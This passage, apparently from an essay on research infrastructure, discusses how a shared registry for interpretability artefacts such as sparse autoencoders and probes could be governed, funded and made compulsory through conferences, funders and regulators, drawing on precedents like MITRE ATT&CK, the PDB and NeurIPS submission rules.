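| Independence from any one lab | Neuronpedia is a non-profit project, but it stores many of its files on the Hub |
| Verification | Benchmarks and automatic scores for SAEs, but no routine checks by an archive |
| Shared ontology | Neuronpedia's 34 standard hook points, which name places in a model but not behaviours |
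| Lasting funds | Grants and donations |
| Rules for dangerous findings | Security researchers' practice of coordinated disclosure, which a registry could adopt |

For governance, Biecek and colleagues propose a non-profit consortium with several levels of verification, modelled on MITRE ATT&CK. ATT&CK is a public catalogue of hackers' methods, arranged in a table by the attacker's aim, and security companies around the world use its terms. Its adoption shows that a shared vocabulary can spread without a legal requirement.

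ATT&CK is less suitable as a model for governance because a single non-profit company, MITRE, runs it and gets most of its money from the US government. That dependence put another MITRE project at risk in April 2025. MITRE warned that its government contract for the CVE programme, which assigns the standard identifiers for software flaws, was about to expire, and officials extended it only at the last moment. The wwPDB is a better precedent for a consortium because its members have separate funders.

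### Is it too early to integrate?

Biecek and colleagues discuss the objection that integration may be premature. On this view, the groups that audit, explain and steer models have separate methods because they ask different questions, and forcing them together could dilute their expertise without producing anything new.

They accept that integrating too soon can do harm, but argue that these groups all study trained models and face similar problems, so the groups would benefit from common terms, standards and meetings while keeping their own methods. They compare this to the Society for Neuroscience, which gave anatomists, physiologists and psychologists a place to learn from one another without abolishing their fields.

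The comparison supports joint conferences better than a joint database, because scientists must agree on definitions to share a database but not to attend a conference. Definitions in interpretability are still changing. Dalili and Mahdavi (2026) argue in *Subspace-Aware Sparse Autoencoders for Effective Mechanistic Interpretability* that some concepts occupy several dimensions, so a standard SAE splits them among many latents. In Mistral 7B, for example, the activations for the twelve months form a ring. Their method represents the months mainly with two groups of directions, while the standard SAE they compared it with used twelve latents.

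An ontology that defined a feature as one latent could not represent such a group. A registry could let each research community choose its own terms for findings, and a small committee could add a term to the shared dictionary once several communities were using it.

### Who could make deposition compulsory?

AI researchers publish mainly at conferences, so conferences could do most of what journals did for the PDB, though their current rules are weaker. NeurIPS, one of the largest AI conferences, asked authors in its 2025 paper checklist whether they had provided open access to their data and code, with enough instructions to reproduce the main results. Authors had to complete the checklist but could answer "no", and reviewers couldn't reject a paper merely for leaving out code unless the code was central to its contribution. NeurIPS also asked whether authors had documented any new assets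 and respected the licences of existing ones, but it didn't require a permanent archive or an identifier.

NeurIPS was stricter with papers whose main contribution was a dataset. In 2025 its datasets and benchmarks track required authors to make the data available when they submitted the paper, with a description in the Croissant format. Organisers could reject a paper without review if it did not comply. AI conferences can therefore enforce a deposit rule. Hosting sites such as the Hub made this one easier to follow by generating much of the Croissant file automatically.

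A similar rule for interpretability could require papers that make claims about particular latents, probes or graphs to include a registry identifier for each artefact before final acceptance. Most AI conferences hide authors' names from reviewers, so the registry would have to offer anonymous access during review. For closed models, the rule should let authors register the finding without depositing the files.

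Biecek and colleagues ask conferences to create a submission category for in-depth studies of single models, with reviewers who judge them on rigour of analysis and reliability of evidence. This would reward researchers for producing the findings that a registry needs, whereas compulsory deposition can only collect work they already have a reason to do.

Funders could act sooner than conferences, whose organisers change from year to year. NSF has required a data management plan with every proposal since 2011, but applicants choose where to put their data. The private funds that support Neuronpedia also pay for some of the research that produces SAEs and probes. They could require researchers to deposit these artefacts in a registry before receiving the final payment. This rule would cover researchers who publish on blogs as well as those who write conference papers.

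Conferences and funders have little power over a company that pays for its own research and publishes it on its own website. Regulators such as the European Commission can already inspect models. A government could also require companies that cite interpretability results as evidence of a model's safety to register those results, with the model's hash and a list of the experiments. Companies would then have to identify their evidence publicly, even if they kept the files private.

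A conference can't reasonably require identifiers from a registry that has no staff to issue them, and funders may not pay for staff until there are deposits to process. A new registry could start by creating records for artefacts that are already public, such as Gemma Scope 2 and the SAEs on Neuronpedia. It would then have records to show funders before it asked researchers to submit any.
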